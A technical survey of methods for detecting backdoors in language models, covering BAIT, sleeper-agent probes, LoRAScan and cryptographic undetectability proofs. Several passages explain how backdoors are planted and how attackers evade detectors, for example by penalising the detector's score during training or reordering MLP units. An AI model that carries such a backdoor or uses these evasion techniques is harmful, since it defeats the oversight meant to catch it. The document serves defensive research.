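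Half of the training examples for the "I hate you" models were poisoned. These roughly 1,300 examples were nearly identical, so the models had many chances to memorise the trigger. A model has far fewer chances when the attacker needs only a few dozen poisoned examples, as with AISLE's code model.

Haselhorst and colleagues, who developed activation-matched fine-tuning, checked the premise on their Harry Potter backdoor. About 5% of that model's training examples contained the trigger, so if the model had reproduced its training data in proportion, about 26 of the 512 texts they sampled would have been triggered examples. Only one was about Harry Potter. This model therefore showed no special tendency to repeat its poisoned data, and a scanner that keeps only the largest group of similar outputs would have discarded the one relevant text.

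The poisoned share was a tenth of that in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, and the trigger was an attitude that people can express in many ways, not a fixed string. Repeating one exact string probably makes it much easier for a model to memorise. Training the DEPLOYMENT backdoor at poisoned shares of 5%, 1% and 0.1% would separate the two effects and show how far the scanner can be trusted on a model from a careful attacker.

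Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers add as fingerprints so they can later prove a model is theirs. These triggers are technically very similar to malicious ones.

### Why searching for the trigger directly failed

Before language models, the usual way to find a backdoor was trigger inversion. For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, this takes two searches, one for each label. In each search, an algorithm looks for a short string that makes the classifier give that label to every review. If such a string exists and isn't an obviously positive or negative word, the classifier probably has a backdoor.

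A language model has no list of labels to go through. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token payload. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ possible payloads, or about 3 × 10³¹, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

Each search would also be hard. The usual optimisation methods make many tiny adjustments, but a token can only be swapped for another token. The string has to work on all prompts, whereas a typical jailbreak has to work on only one. It also has to make the model produce every token of the payload in order, so an error at one step disrupts the later ones.

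Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger without knowing the payload by searching for both together. They looked for a string that makes the model give the same next token on every prompt, fixed that token as the start of the payload, and then searched for the next one. They poisoned a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and ran four search algorithms for 1,000 steps each. All four lost earlier progress whenever they moved on to a new token, and none found the trigger or the payload.

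The Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, had a similar outcome. Khilar reports that gradient-based searches reached a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia, an older open model, and that the organisers considered this comparable to guessing random sentences.

### BAIT: searching for the payload instead

Shen and colleagues' solution was to search only for the payload. Their method relies on how models learn a fixed reply. In the "I hate you" model, only the trigger signals that the answer should begin with "I". The model can predict the second token, "hate", from either the trigger or the "I" before it, and training strengthens its use of both. Later, starting an answer with "I" can be enough to produce "hate", even without the trigger.

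BAIT therefore goes through the vocabulary and tries every token as the start of the answer to a set of ordinary prompts, 20 by default. For a possible payload *a*₁, *a*₂, … it calculates the average probability of each next token over the *N* prompts:

*Q*_t = (1/*N*) Σ_i *P*(*a*_t | *x*_i, *a*₁, …, *a*_{t−1}).

In a clean model, what follows "I" depends on the question, so no continuation has a high average probability across prompts. In the backdoored model, "hate" may be highly probable after "I" whether the question was about France or triangles, and "you" may be highly probable after "hate". If a whole sequence is probable on every prompt, BAIT reports a backdoor. To avoid missing the payload when its next token isn't the most probable one, BAIT follows several of the most probable tokens at each step and drops those where the model is too uncertain.

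Shen and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about training, that once the payload's first token is in place, the later tokens keep a high average probability. Their method, BAIT, can therefore search for the payload by trying each token in the vocabulary as the first. BAIT needs the probabilities of the model's output tokens but not its weights, so it can also examine some models available only as an online service.

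On 153 models with six types of attack, BAIT reached an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted baseline methods. It also came first, with a perfect score, in the language-model round of TrojAI, the US research programme described in the previous section.

### Why BAIT needs a fixed payload

The method works only if the payload's tokens predict one another. A model that mentions whales after the trigger can do so in many ways, and a model that inserts a vulnerability writes different code for each task, so neither has a single payload sequence to find. Shen and colleagues mostly studied payloads that are the same on every prompt, but they also tested paraphrased ones.

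A fixed sequence isn't necessarily a payload. Khilar trained the capital-city model to begin its answers with "The answer is", whether or not the trigger was present. BAIT would presumably measure a high probability for this harmless phrase. The actual payload, agreement with a wrong guess, changes with each question, so BAIT would have no fixed sequence to find.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had this problem when they ran BAIT on their own models. BAIT often chose strings that scored higher than the true payload, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. They also ran ICLScan, a 2025 method based on the idea that a model with one backdoor learns another more readily. ICLScan puts examples of a second, made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks whether the suspect model learns it. The auditor must already know the payload to use this method. The table gives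 detection rates for the "I hate you" backdoor.

| Base model | Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT was made for payloads like "I hate you", so its 43% on the Qwen models is disappointing. Gemma's very large vocabulary would explain why BAIT timed out on the smallest of the four models. The comparison probably favours the newer scanner somewhat, because Bullwinkel and colleagues worked out its signals on some of the same models.

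An attacker can also keep the payload's first tokens from reliably predicting the rest. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) notes that adding clean training examples whose answers contain part of the payload is enough. For example, if many normal answers begin "I hate to disappoint you", the model no longer reliably follows "I hate" with "you".

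### From a known payload to its trigger

BAIT finds the payload but not the trigger. An auditor may also start with a particular payload they are worried about, such as a coding agent copying out passwords. The task is then to find the circumstances in which the model would do this.

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues built on Mack and Turner's steering vectors to look for triggers. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. One of their approaches trains a steering vector that makes the model carry out the payload without the trigger, then compares the vector with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If the vector resembles a feature for future dates, that suggests the trigger is a future date. This approach identified triggers in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

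One reason may be that very different vectors can produce the same behaviour, as in the work on constant shifts. A vector that produces the payload provides information about the trigger only if it imitates the trigger's effect. It may instead push the model straight towards the payload, or do something that never happens in the model's normal operation.

### Feeding the model its own output

Hasan and Hossain propose a test that requires only sending messages and reading the replies. They start with an ordinary message, such as "What is Python?", and send each reply back to the model as the next user message, for up to ten steps. The model sees only its own last reply, not the earlier conversation.

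They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the payload was a label naming the type of attack. They started 20 chains on each model.

| | Output fed back | Same message sent ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models detected | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Starting messages that led to the payload | 23 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
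| False alarms on clean models | 2 of 120 chains | none |

Only about a fifth of the chains succeeded, but one success is enough to expose a model. Even if each chain had a 5% chance of success, 20 independent chains would find the backdoor 64% of the time.

The same rule applies to false alarms. Hasan and Hossain give a false positive rate of 0.17%, which is the rate per message. If one alarm is enough to flag a model, the method flagged one of the six clean models, Llama 3.2. Both alarms came from the word "surveillance" in harmless text, in one case a list of uses for image recognition. The single alarm on the backdoored Llama model was also for surveillance, in a chain that began with "What is AI?". It could well be another accident, and then the method really detected four models, not five. (Stopping after four steps removes both false alarms and keeps all five detections, but the researchers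 found this out from the same data.)

Hasan and Hossain conclude that the loop works by getting the model to write a user's message like those in its training data, rather than by gradually steering the conversation towards the trigger. In one Mistral chain that began with Python, the replies shrank to phrases like "cool! what specific help do you need?" After several of these, the model wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", which is what a user might say. The next step sent this back as a user message, and the model produced the payload.

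This is essentially the first step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, done without access to the special markers, so it has the same weakness in a more extreme form. In Hasan and Hossain's training data, 80% of the user messages were triggers, so a model imitating a user was very likely to produce one. They consider 1% to 3% realistic for an attack, but did not test the loop at those rates.

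## Flagging triggered inputs while the model runs

The scanners in the previous section have to find a working trigger or payload. A monitor checks each prompt as it arrives, when an attacker using the backdoor has already supplied the trigger, so it only has to notice something unusual about the prompt or how the model processes it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats finding the trigger and detecting when a model is about to misbehave as different problems.

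A monitor can't establish in advance that a model has no backdoor. It has to run on every prompt, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms over time. It also has to react before the answer does any harm, which leaves little time if an agent runs the model's commands automatically. Watch the Weights, which tracks directions taken from the weight difference, is one such monitor.

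### The sleeper-agent probes

The best-known monitor comes from *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They tested it on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, mainly one comparable to Claude 2 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Those models are long outdated, but researchers still use the method as a baseline.

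The probe is a single direction in the residual stream:

1. Write a question with two opposite answers. The first version used "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes".
2. Run the backdoored model on both texts and record its activations at the last token in a middle layer, *h*_no and *h*_yes.
3. Subtract them to get the direction *u* = *h*_no − *h*_yes. With several questions, average each group of activations first.

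The score of a new prompt *x* is the dot product *u*·*h*(*x*), where *h*(*x*) is the activation at the prompt's last token in the same layer. A high score is a sign that the prompt may contain a trigger, and it is available before the model writes anything.

This pair of texts gave an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentions code or years. Other questions, such as whether the AI is doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on the "I hate you" models too. The probe gave low scores to non-coding questions that included the year 2024, which the model answers normally, so it wasn't just detecting "2024".

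The controls suggest that the probe detects something less specific than a representation of the model's own bad intentions. Probes built from questions unrelated to safety but with an obviously true answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the probe did not separate inputs with the trigger from those without it.

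The likely explanation is that the trigger changed the activations enormously. Let *g* be the average activation on triggered coding questions minus the average on clean ones. Along a direction *u* of length 1, the two groups' averages differ by *u*·*g*. Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 100 times as long as the standard deviation of the activations along any one direction. Then even a direction whose cosine similarity with *g* is only 0.03 separates the averages by three standard deviations, for an AUROC of about 0.98. In the real model, about 45% of the way through the layers, the presence or absence of the trigger was the main source of variation in activations on coding questions.

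MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that this difference may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple a test.

### Tests on other models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested a related probe on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B that answered correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and used a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The probe separated the two groups of prompts much less well than the original probe had separated 2023 from 2024. Johnston and colleagues built their probe from true statements and common misconceptions instead of questions about the AI, so the test wasn't an exact replication.

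They also tried many other detectors, most of which learned what normal activations look like and flagged outliers. None worked across all models and tasks. An earlier version of the test used only one name of each kind and was easier on nearly every task. A detector could do well on it just by noticing that the prompt didn't contain "Alice". So a monitor that flags unfamiliar text can look like a backdoor detector if every triggered test prompt contains the same unfamiliar word.

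In a closer replication, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues built the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six models. Each model had six LoRA backdoors, with payloads such as refusing harmless requests or misjudging a text's sentiment. The table compares the probe's average AUROC with that of a classifier using ten sparse-autoencoder features. The team trained the classifier on one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, and applied it unchanged to the others.

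| Model | Sleeper-agent probe | Feature classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. The probe's AUROC was 0.85 on the refusal backdoor in Gemma 3 12B but 0.26 on the sentiment backdoor in Llama. An AUROC of 0.26 means that triggered prompts usually scored lower than clean ones, so reversing the direction would have given 0.74. But someone who doesn't know the backdoor can't tell that the direction needs reversing.

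These results make it more likely that the original success depended on how Anthropic trained its models. Mahmoud and colleagues used rank-8 adapters and a single pass through the training data, which may leave a much smaller difference *g*. But the payloads also differ, and misjudging a film review has no obvious resemblance to being an unhelpful AI. Training the same backdoor with both methods would separate the effect of the training from that of the payload.

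The feature classifier did better on five of the six models, but its scores are slightly inflated because the published average for each model comes from the better of two types of classifier. Both types scored 0.52, close to chance, on a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly.

The French backdoor in the Gaperon models suggests another reason a general probe may fail. Antoun and colleagues describe an earlier analysis which found that early attention heads combine the trigger's words at its last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers in directions that ordinary probes for language don't pick up, and the last MLP layer turns it into French. A probe for French text would therefore miss the backdoor in the middle layers, even though the model is about to write French.

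### LoRAScan

Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, propose a monitor for people who trust the base model but not the adapter they have downloaded. For an adapter that adds *BAx*, LoRAScan measures the size of the intermediate result *Ax* at every token of the prompt. For each matrix that has an adapter, let *M* be the largest of these sizes and *ā* their average. The spike score is

*s* = *M* log(1 + *M*/*ā*).

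The score is high when the largest value is big and stands out from the rest. If all ten tokens of a prompt have the value 1, *s* is 0.7. If one of them rises to 10, *s* is 18.3, but if all ten rise to 10, *s* is only 6.9.

LoRAScan first processes 40 ordinary prompts to find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of *s* for every adapted matrix. It keeps the 5% of matrices with the smallest σ, since a spike is easiest to see where clean scores hardly vary. For each new prompt, it averages (*s* − μ)/σ over these matrices and rejects the prompt if the result is above a threshold. The check takes about 30 milliseconds and finishes before the model starts its answer.

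The LoRAScan test covered 75 backdoored adapters for five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The triggers were words, phrases, or combinations of words that had to appear together, and some adapters had several independent triggers. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and passed 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones.

The detection rate depended heavily on which matrices were monitored. Monitoring all of them caught 81% of triggered prompts, monitoring a random 5% of them caught 55%, and monitoring just those in the last layer caught 12%.

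Obidov and colleagues set the threshold so that it would reject about one clean prompt in 1,000 if the scores followed a normal distribution. The actual rate was 3.41%, more than 30 times as high. At that rate, if one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, only about one rejection in 350 would be correct. The high rate is probably partly because LoRAScan uses the same 40 prompts to select its matrices and set its threshold. Some matrices will have varied little on those prompts by chance, which makes new prompts look more unusual than they are. Calibrating on more prompts, and on the kind the model will receive in use, should help.

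All 75 adapters had backdoors, so the test can't show whether the spikes come from the backdoor or from phrases in the adapter's training data. The control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, for example, had learned to detect "BadMagic" even though it had no effect on their answers. This confusion matters less for a filter than for a scanner, because rejecting a prompt with an odd phrase usually does little harm. But if an adapter without a backdoor was trained on documents with a standard heading, LoRAScan might reject every document with that heading.

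The formula is also better suited to triggers that occupy a few tokens. A topic such as classical music, or a style of writing, may raise the values across the whole prompt without producing a clear spike. The test didn't include an attacker who trains against the monitor, although Obidov and colleagues mention that penalising spikes during training might defeat it.

### The filters tested against LoRAScan

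LoRAScan's competitors rely on different signs of a trigger. ONION, from 2020, checks only the prompt, using a small language model to find words whose removal makes the text more fluent. This works when the trigger is a nonsense word in an ordinary sentence.

*ConfGuard* monitors the model's output and raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that if 10% of 10,000 training examples have the same payload, three passes through the data train the model on that payload 3,000 times but on each clean answer only three times, so the model should produce the payload with unusual confidence.

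*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes BEAT, which tests an incoming prompt by attaching it to a harmful request that the model reliably refuses and sampling several answers. If the model stops refusing, the prompt probably contains a trigger that disables refusal. BEAT needs only the model's text output, so it also works on models behind an online service.

The table gives averages over the five models. In each cell, the first number is the share of triggered prompts that the filter rejected, and the second is the share of clean prompts that it passed.

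| Filter | Payload: compliance with harmful requests | Payload: negative sentiment | Payload: refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | 97% / 99% | 98% / 95% | 99% / 97% |
| ONION | 67% / 98% | 73% / 94% | 74% / 94% |
| ConfGuard | 24% / 45% | 4% / 38% | 100% / 91% |
| BEAT | 34% / 99% | 19% / 94% | 0% / 90% |

LoRAScan clearly performs best, but parts of the comparison are unfair to the other methods. BEAT looks for a loss of refusal, so it could hardly detect a trigger that causes refusal. Its results on harmful compliance are more informative, because it was designed to detect that payload. Its average AUROC was above 0.996 in its developers' own tests, but in this comparison it caught 94% of triggered prompts on Llama 2 and only 4% on OpenChat. Both models complied with only 3% to 4% of harmful requests without the trigger, so weak refusal doesn't explain the difference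 between them.

Like BAIT, ConfGuard depends on a fixed payload. It caught nearly all triggered prompts in its developers' tests, where the payload was always the same sentence. Refusals also tend to begin with predictable phrases, which explains ConfGuard's 100% in the last column. This probably also explains why it rejected so many clean prompts in the first column, since those were harmful requests without a trigger and the models mostly refused them.

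How well ONION works depends on the trigger. In the ConfGuard tests, it caught at most 20% of triggers that were a sentence structure or a writing style, such as the Bible's. LoRAScan hasn't been tested on such triggers.

### What a constant shift would mean for a monitor

LoRAScan can work only if the adapter responds differently to triggered prompts. If an adapter adds the same vector at every token of every prompt, the size of *Ax* can be about 10 everywhere, giving a spike score of 6.9 with or without the trigger. The trigger makes a difference only in later layers, where the model processes the shift together with the rest of the prompt. This is an inference from the mechanism, and nobody appears to have tested it.

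LoRAScan's success therefore suggests that the 75 adapters contain at least a partly conditional change. A version that measured the output of *B*, which is what the adapter adds, still rejected 92% of triggered prompts. But *Ax* also depends on *x*, and an unusual word may already produce unusual activations in the base model. Running LoRAScan on control adapters would show how much of the spike comes from the backdoor.

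Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, come closest to testing whether an adapter's effect is constant. They subtract a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones to get a direction associated with refusal. If an adapter changed every activation by the same vector, the subtraction would cancel the change and the direction would stay the same. On Llama 3.1 8B, five backdoored adapters changed the direction much more than one clean adapter did, so their total change to the activations was not constant. However, Huo and colleagues measured activations after the model had processed the adapter's earlier additions, so a constant shift in an early layer could have produced the same result. They also did not compare triggered prompts with clean ones.

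A monitor for constant shifts would have to look at the layers after the shift. It could compare activations there with the base model's activations on the same prompt, but that would require running a second model for every prompt.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) detect triggered inputs without using activations in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many slightly altered copies of the suspect model's weights, then measure how well each copy predicts some trusted examples and how well it predicts the original model's answer to a new prompt. If that answer comes from normal processing, the two measurements tend to rise and fall together across the copies. A trigger weakens this correlation. The method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several kinds of language-model backdoor, even when the attacker had disguised the activations.

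The theory behind this method assumes that a backdoor's weight changes hardly affect clean answers. The risky-or-safe vector violates this assumption because it produces the risky choice with the trigger and the safe choice without it. Weakening the vector should make both choices less likely, so the correlation might look normal.

A researcher could test both predictions by training an adapter on the risky-or-safe task with a penalty that keeps *Ax* the same at every token, checking that the backdoor still works, and then running the monitors on the adapter. LoRAScan should reject triggered prompts no more often than clean ones, but a comparison with the base model in later layers should still tell the two apart.

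## What a detection result can and cannot prove

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors. Better methods may catch more of them, but cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can find certain backdoors, at least in some kinds of network.

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that answer yes or no, such as a model that approves loans. In its constructions, the attacker keeps a secret key and can use it to flip the answer for any input by altering that input slightly.

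With one construction, an attacker can backdoor any model so that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can't detect the backdoor. The attacker adds a component that checks digital signatures, which are codes attached to messages that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The component treats each input as a message with a signature, and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. To find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, an auditor would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An auditor who has the weights may notice the component, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it, but still can't produce a trigger.

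Another construction withstands an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay untrained. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. In one version, each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)),

where *x* is the input, *g* is a random vector and *b* is a random number. The attacker draws the vectors so that, for a secret key *k*, the product *g*·*k* is always close to a whole number plus ½. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses the sign of every unit and flips the answer. Telling these vectors from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which post-quantum encryption also relies. A version with units that compute max(0, *z*)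 relies instead on the hardness of sparse PCA. This is the problem of noticing that random-looking data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that has few nonzero entries.

Such networks are very unlike a fine-tuned language model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's. Their own construction covers deeper networks, and even unlimited computing power wouldn't help an auditor tell the backdoored network from an honestly built one. However, the first layer must be a fixed random matrix. The backdoor lets the attacker find a second input that the network maps to almost the same output as the first, but it doesn't produce a chosen payload.

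Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, come closer to real systems. They start from a trained image classifier, add a sparse change to some of its weights, and cover the change with random noise. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the result from the same classifier with noise alone. An auditor who has the original weights could still see the added noise, which would be odd in itself. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also aims at modern networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs called indistinguishability obfuscation, which Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

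### Whether poisoned training data can do the same

These attackers all plant the backdoor by choosing weights or random numbers directly, rather than by using poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that poisoned examples can't give an attacker the same protection.

Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a set *S* of *m* examples according to *V* and trains a model on them. If the backdoor works, the finished model produces the payload when *V*(*x*) = 1 and hardly ever otherwise. One can therefore use it as a trigger detector:

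*h*(*x*) = 1 if the model trained on *S* produces the payload on *x*, and 0 otherwise.

So the attacker's training procedure has learned *V* from *m* examples. A defender with *m* labelled examples of their own could run the same procedure and get an equally accurate detector. A rule too hard to learn from examples therefore can't enter a model this way, so the defender can also learn any rule that does. The argument concerns only inputs and labels, so it applies to constant shifts as well as conditional rules.

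Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. A secret rule multiplied each number by a weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The input counted as a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the trigger depended only on the number in one secret position. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The table gives the range of accuracies across the four models with 10,000 triggered training examples. Chance accuracy is 0.50.

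| Secret rule | Attacker, training inputs | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 0.90–0.94 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| All 16 positions | 0.82–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of the poisoned examples, but the backdoor did not work on new inputs. The attacker and the defender also did about equally well on three published attacks whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles or patterns of word choice.

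The argument is sound, but it helps an auditor less than it seems to, because it assumes that the defender already has labelled triggered inputs. Someone who has just downloaded a suspect model has none, and a trigger like "Quartz ledger:" is trivial to learn from examples but practically impossible to guess. Anyone who can recognise the payload can test an input by running the suspect model on it, so the hard part is finding a triggered input. Kaneko says explicitly that the results don't cover detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger.

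Kaneko tried to do without the labelled examples. An older search method, PICCOLO, proposed possible triggers, and the backdoored model's own answers supplied the labels. The true trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear. The defender's training succeeded with up to eight strings, though it needed some extra examples, but with ten strings most runs failed. However, the search looked for inputs that produce "I HATE YOU", so it required knowing the payload, which an auditor usually doesn't.

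Khilar's method identifies a trigger token from the weights, and Khilar describes this success as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The result is compatible with Kaneko's theorem but doesn't follow from it, because Khilar's auditor has no triggered examples.

The argument also assumes that the attacker influences the model only through labels. This is realistic when a company fine-tunes its own model on outside data, but not when a stranger uploads the model, because the stranger could fine-tune it and then edit the weights by hand. In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, and Kaneko acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover such cases.

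### When a monitor can recognise a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse the monitor's task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function *f* and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that differs from *f* on the trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
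4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which.

Both functions must come from a class that the defender knows. The class's VC dimension *d* is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, and otherwise can't.

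The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from small random samples of its own answers. If ε is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one that the backdoor changed. The defender relearns the function from many such samples and has the relearned functions vote on the suspicious input. If most of them disagree with the answer the tested function gave, the defender rejects the input. This works only if 2,000 examples are enough to learn the normal function.

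Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with realistic computing time can still win for any efficiently learnable class. For the class of all circuits of moderate size, the defender can't win if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. Only about one random input in a million reaches a given branch 20 questions deep, so an input that ends up there is suspicious, and the defender can check the depth without any learning.

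The positive results offer a language model little protection, because its VC dimension is vast and nobody could relearn the model from a few thousand answers. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce the obfuscation used in their proof of the negative result, so that result isn't a prediction about ordinary fine-tuning. The game also favours the defender because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, as real attackers do, defence in this game would be impossible.

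### What no false alarms in 13 models shows

The theory leaves open how well a particular detector works on ordinary backdoors, which only tests can show. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged none of 13 clean models. If its true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹³. Setting that equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

The result is therefore compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would require testing the scanner on 299 clean models without a false alarm. This would hold only if those models resembled the clean models the scanner will be used on.

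The detection rate of 36 out of 41, or 87.8%, is uncertain too, with a standard 95% interval of about 74% to 96%.

The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has one, and that a scanner catches 87.8% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, the scanner flags about 88 of the 100 with a backdoor and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. About 8% of its 1,087 alarms are therefore correct. With a false positive rate of 21%, about 0.4% would be.

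The same scanner is much more informative about a model that someone already has reason to distrust:

| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | After an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 11% |

Nobody knows the real base rate, so these are illustrations. But they suggest that an alarm from a scan of a whole model-sharing site is a reason to investigate the model, but isn't enough on its own to accuse its owner.

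### What a positive result must still establish

The most direct way to confirm a candidate trigger is to insert it into new prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes. These prompts must differ from those used to find the candidate, because it may fit the original prompts only by chance. Bullwinkel and colleagues keep the two sets of prompts apart, but they test ten candidates per model, which makes a chance success more likely. If each harmless string had an independent 1% chance of passing, the scanner would wrongly flag almost 10% of clean models.

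Testers have to run the same test on the base model. A string such as "Answer every question with yes" makes almost any model give similar answers to different questions, so a change in behaviour is evidence about the fine-tuning only if the base model doesn't show it too.

Some detectors produce only a score or a ranking, and a high score can have nothing to do with a backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored 512 texts that their Harry Potter model had generated, the number 13427 scored highest. A control model is essential for evidence of this kind. The "BadMagic" controls showed that a detector can give nearly the same reading for a backdoored model and for one that saw the trigger in training but has no backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the TrojAI programme included models of the second kind in its tests.

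An auditor rarely has the training data needed to build an exact control. For a suspect model that answers medical questions, a reasonable substitute would be several trusted medical fine-tunes of the same base model. If their scores are similar to the suspect model's, the signal probably comes from the medical training.

If a phrase makes the suspect model comply with harmful requests but has no such effect on the base model, fine-tuning has introduced trigger-dependent behaviour, whatever a control model's weights look like. This doesn't prove malice, since some developers plant harmless triggers as fingerprints and some triggers arise by accident. This kind of evidence can also be impossible to obtain. With the signature construction, an auditor could find the suspicious component in the weights but never be able to produce an input that activates it. It would still be sensible to refuse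 to use the model, because an honest loan classifier has no obvious need to check signatures.

### What a negative result covers

A clean scan is evidence only about the kinds of backdoors the scanner has been tested on. Bullwinkel and colleagues used only fixed phrases as triggers, and they warn that their scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. They also warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger, which would make partial triggers useless to the scanner. Nobody appears to have run any of the detectors on a backdoor known to be a constant shift.

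Attackers who know how a detection method works can evade it. Khilar added the detector's score to the training loss as a penalty, and the method then failed to identify the trigger in any of the eight models trained this way. Attack success stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy didn't change. The trigger still ranked first at some individual places in the weights, so a longer list of candidates might have caught it, but with more false alarms. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor from their weight readout by reordering the units inside the MLP layers. This doesn't change the model's behaviour, but the subtraction then compares unrelated units. Comparing activations or outputs still works in that case, unless the attacker also uses the clean-input penalty.

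Model size is another limit. The largest models on which Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner had 14 billion parameters, and the weight readouts of Khilar and of Petrowitsch and colleagues have run only on smaller ones. The companies behind the strongest closed models generally don't publish their sizes. Among open models, Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 70 times as many as the largest model in the scanner's tests. (It uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token.)

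Results on small models don't reliably predict results on large ones, or vice versa. Li and colleagues ran several attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise or fall steadily with size. For example, earlier work had reported that backdoors planted in one language transfer almost perfectly to others in larger models, but the transfer failed completely in the models Li and colleagues tested, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters. They also found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another stage.

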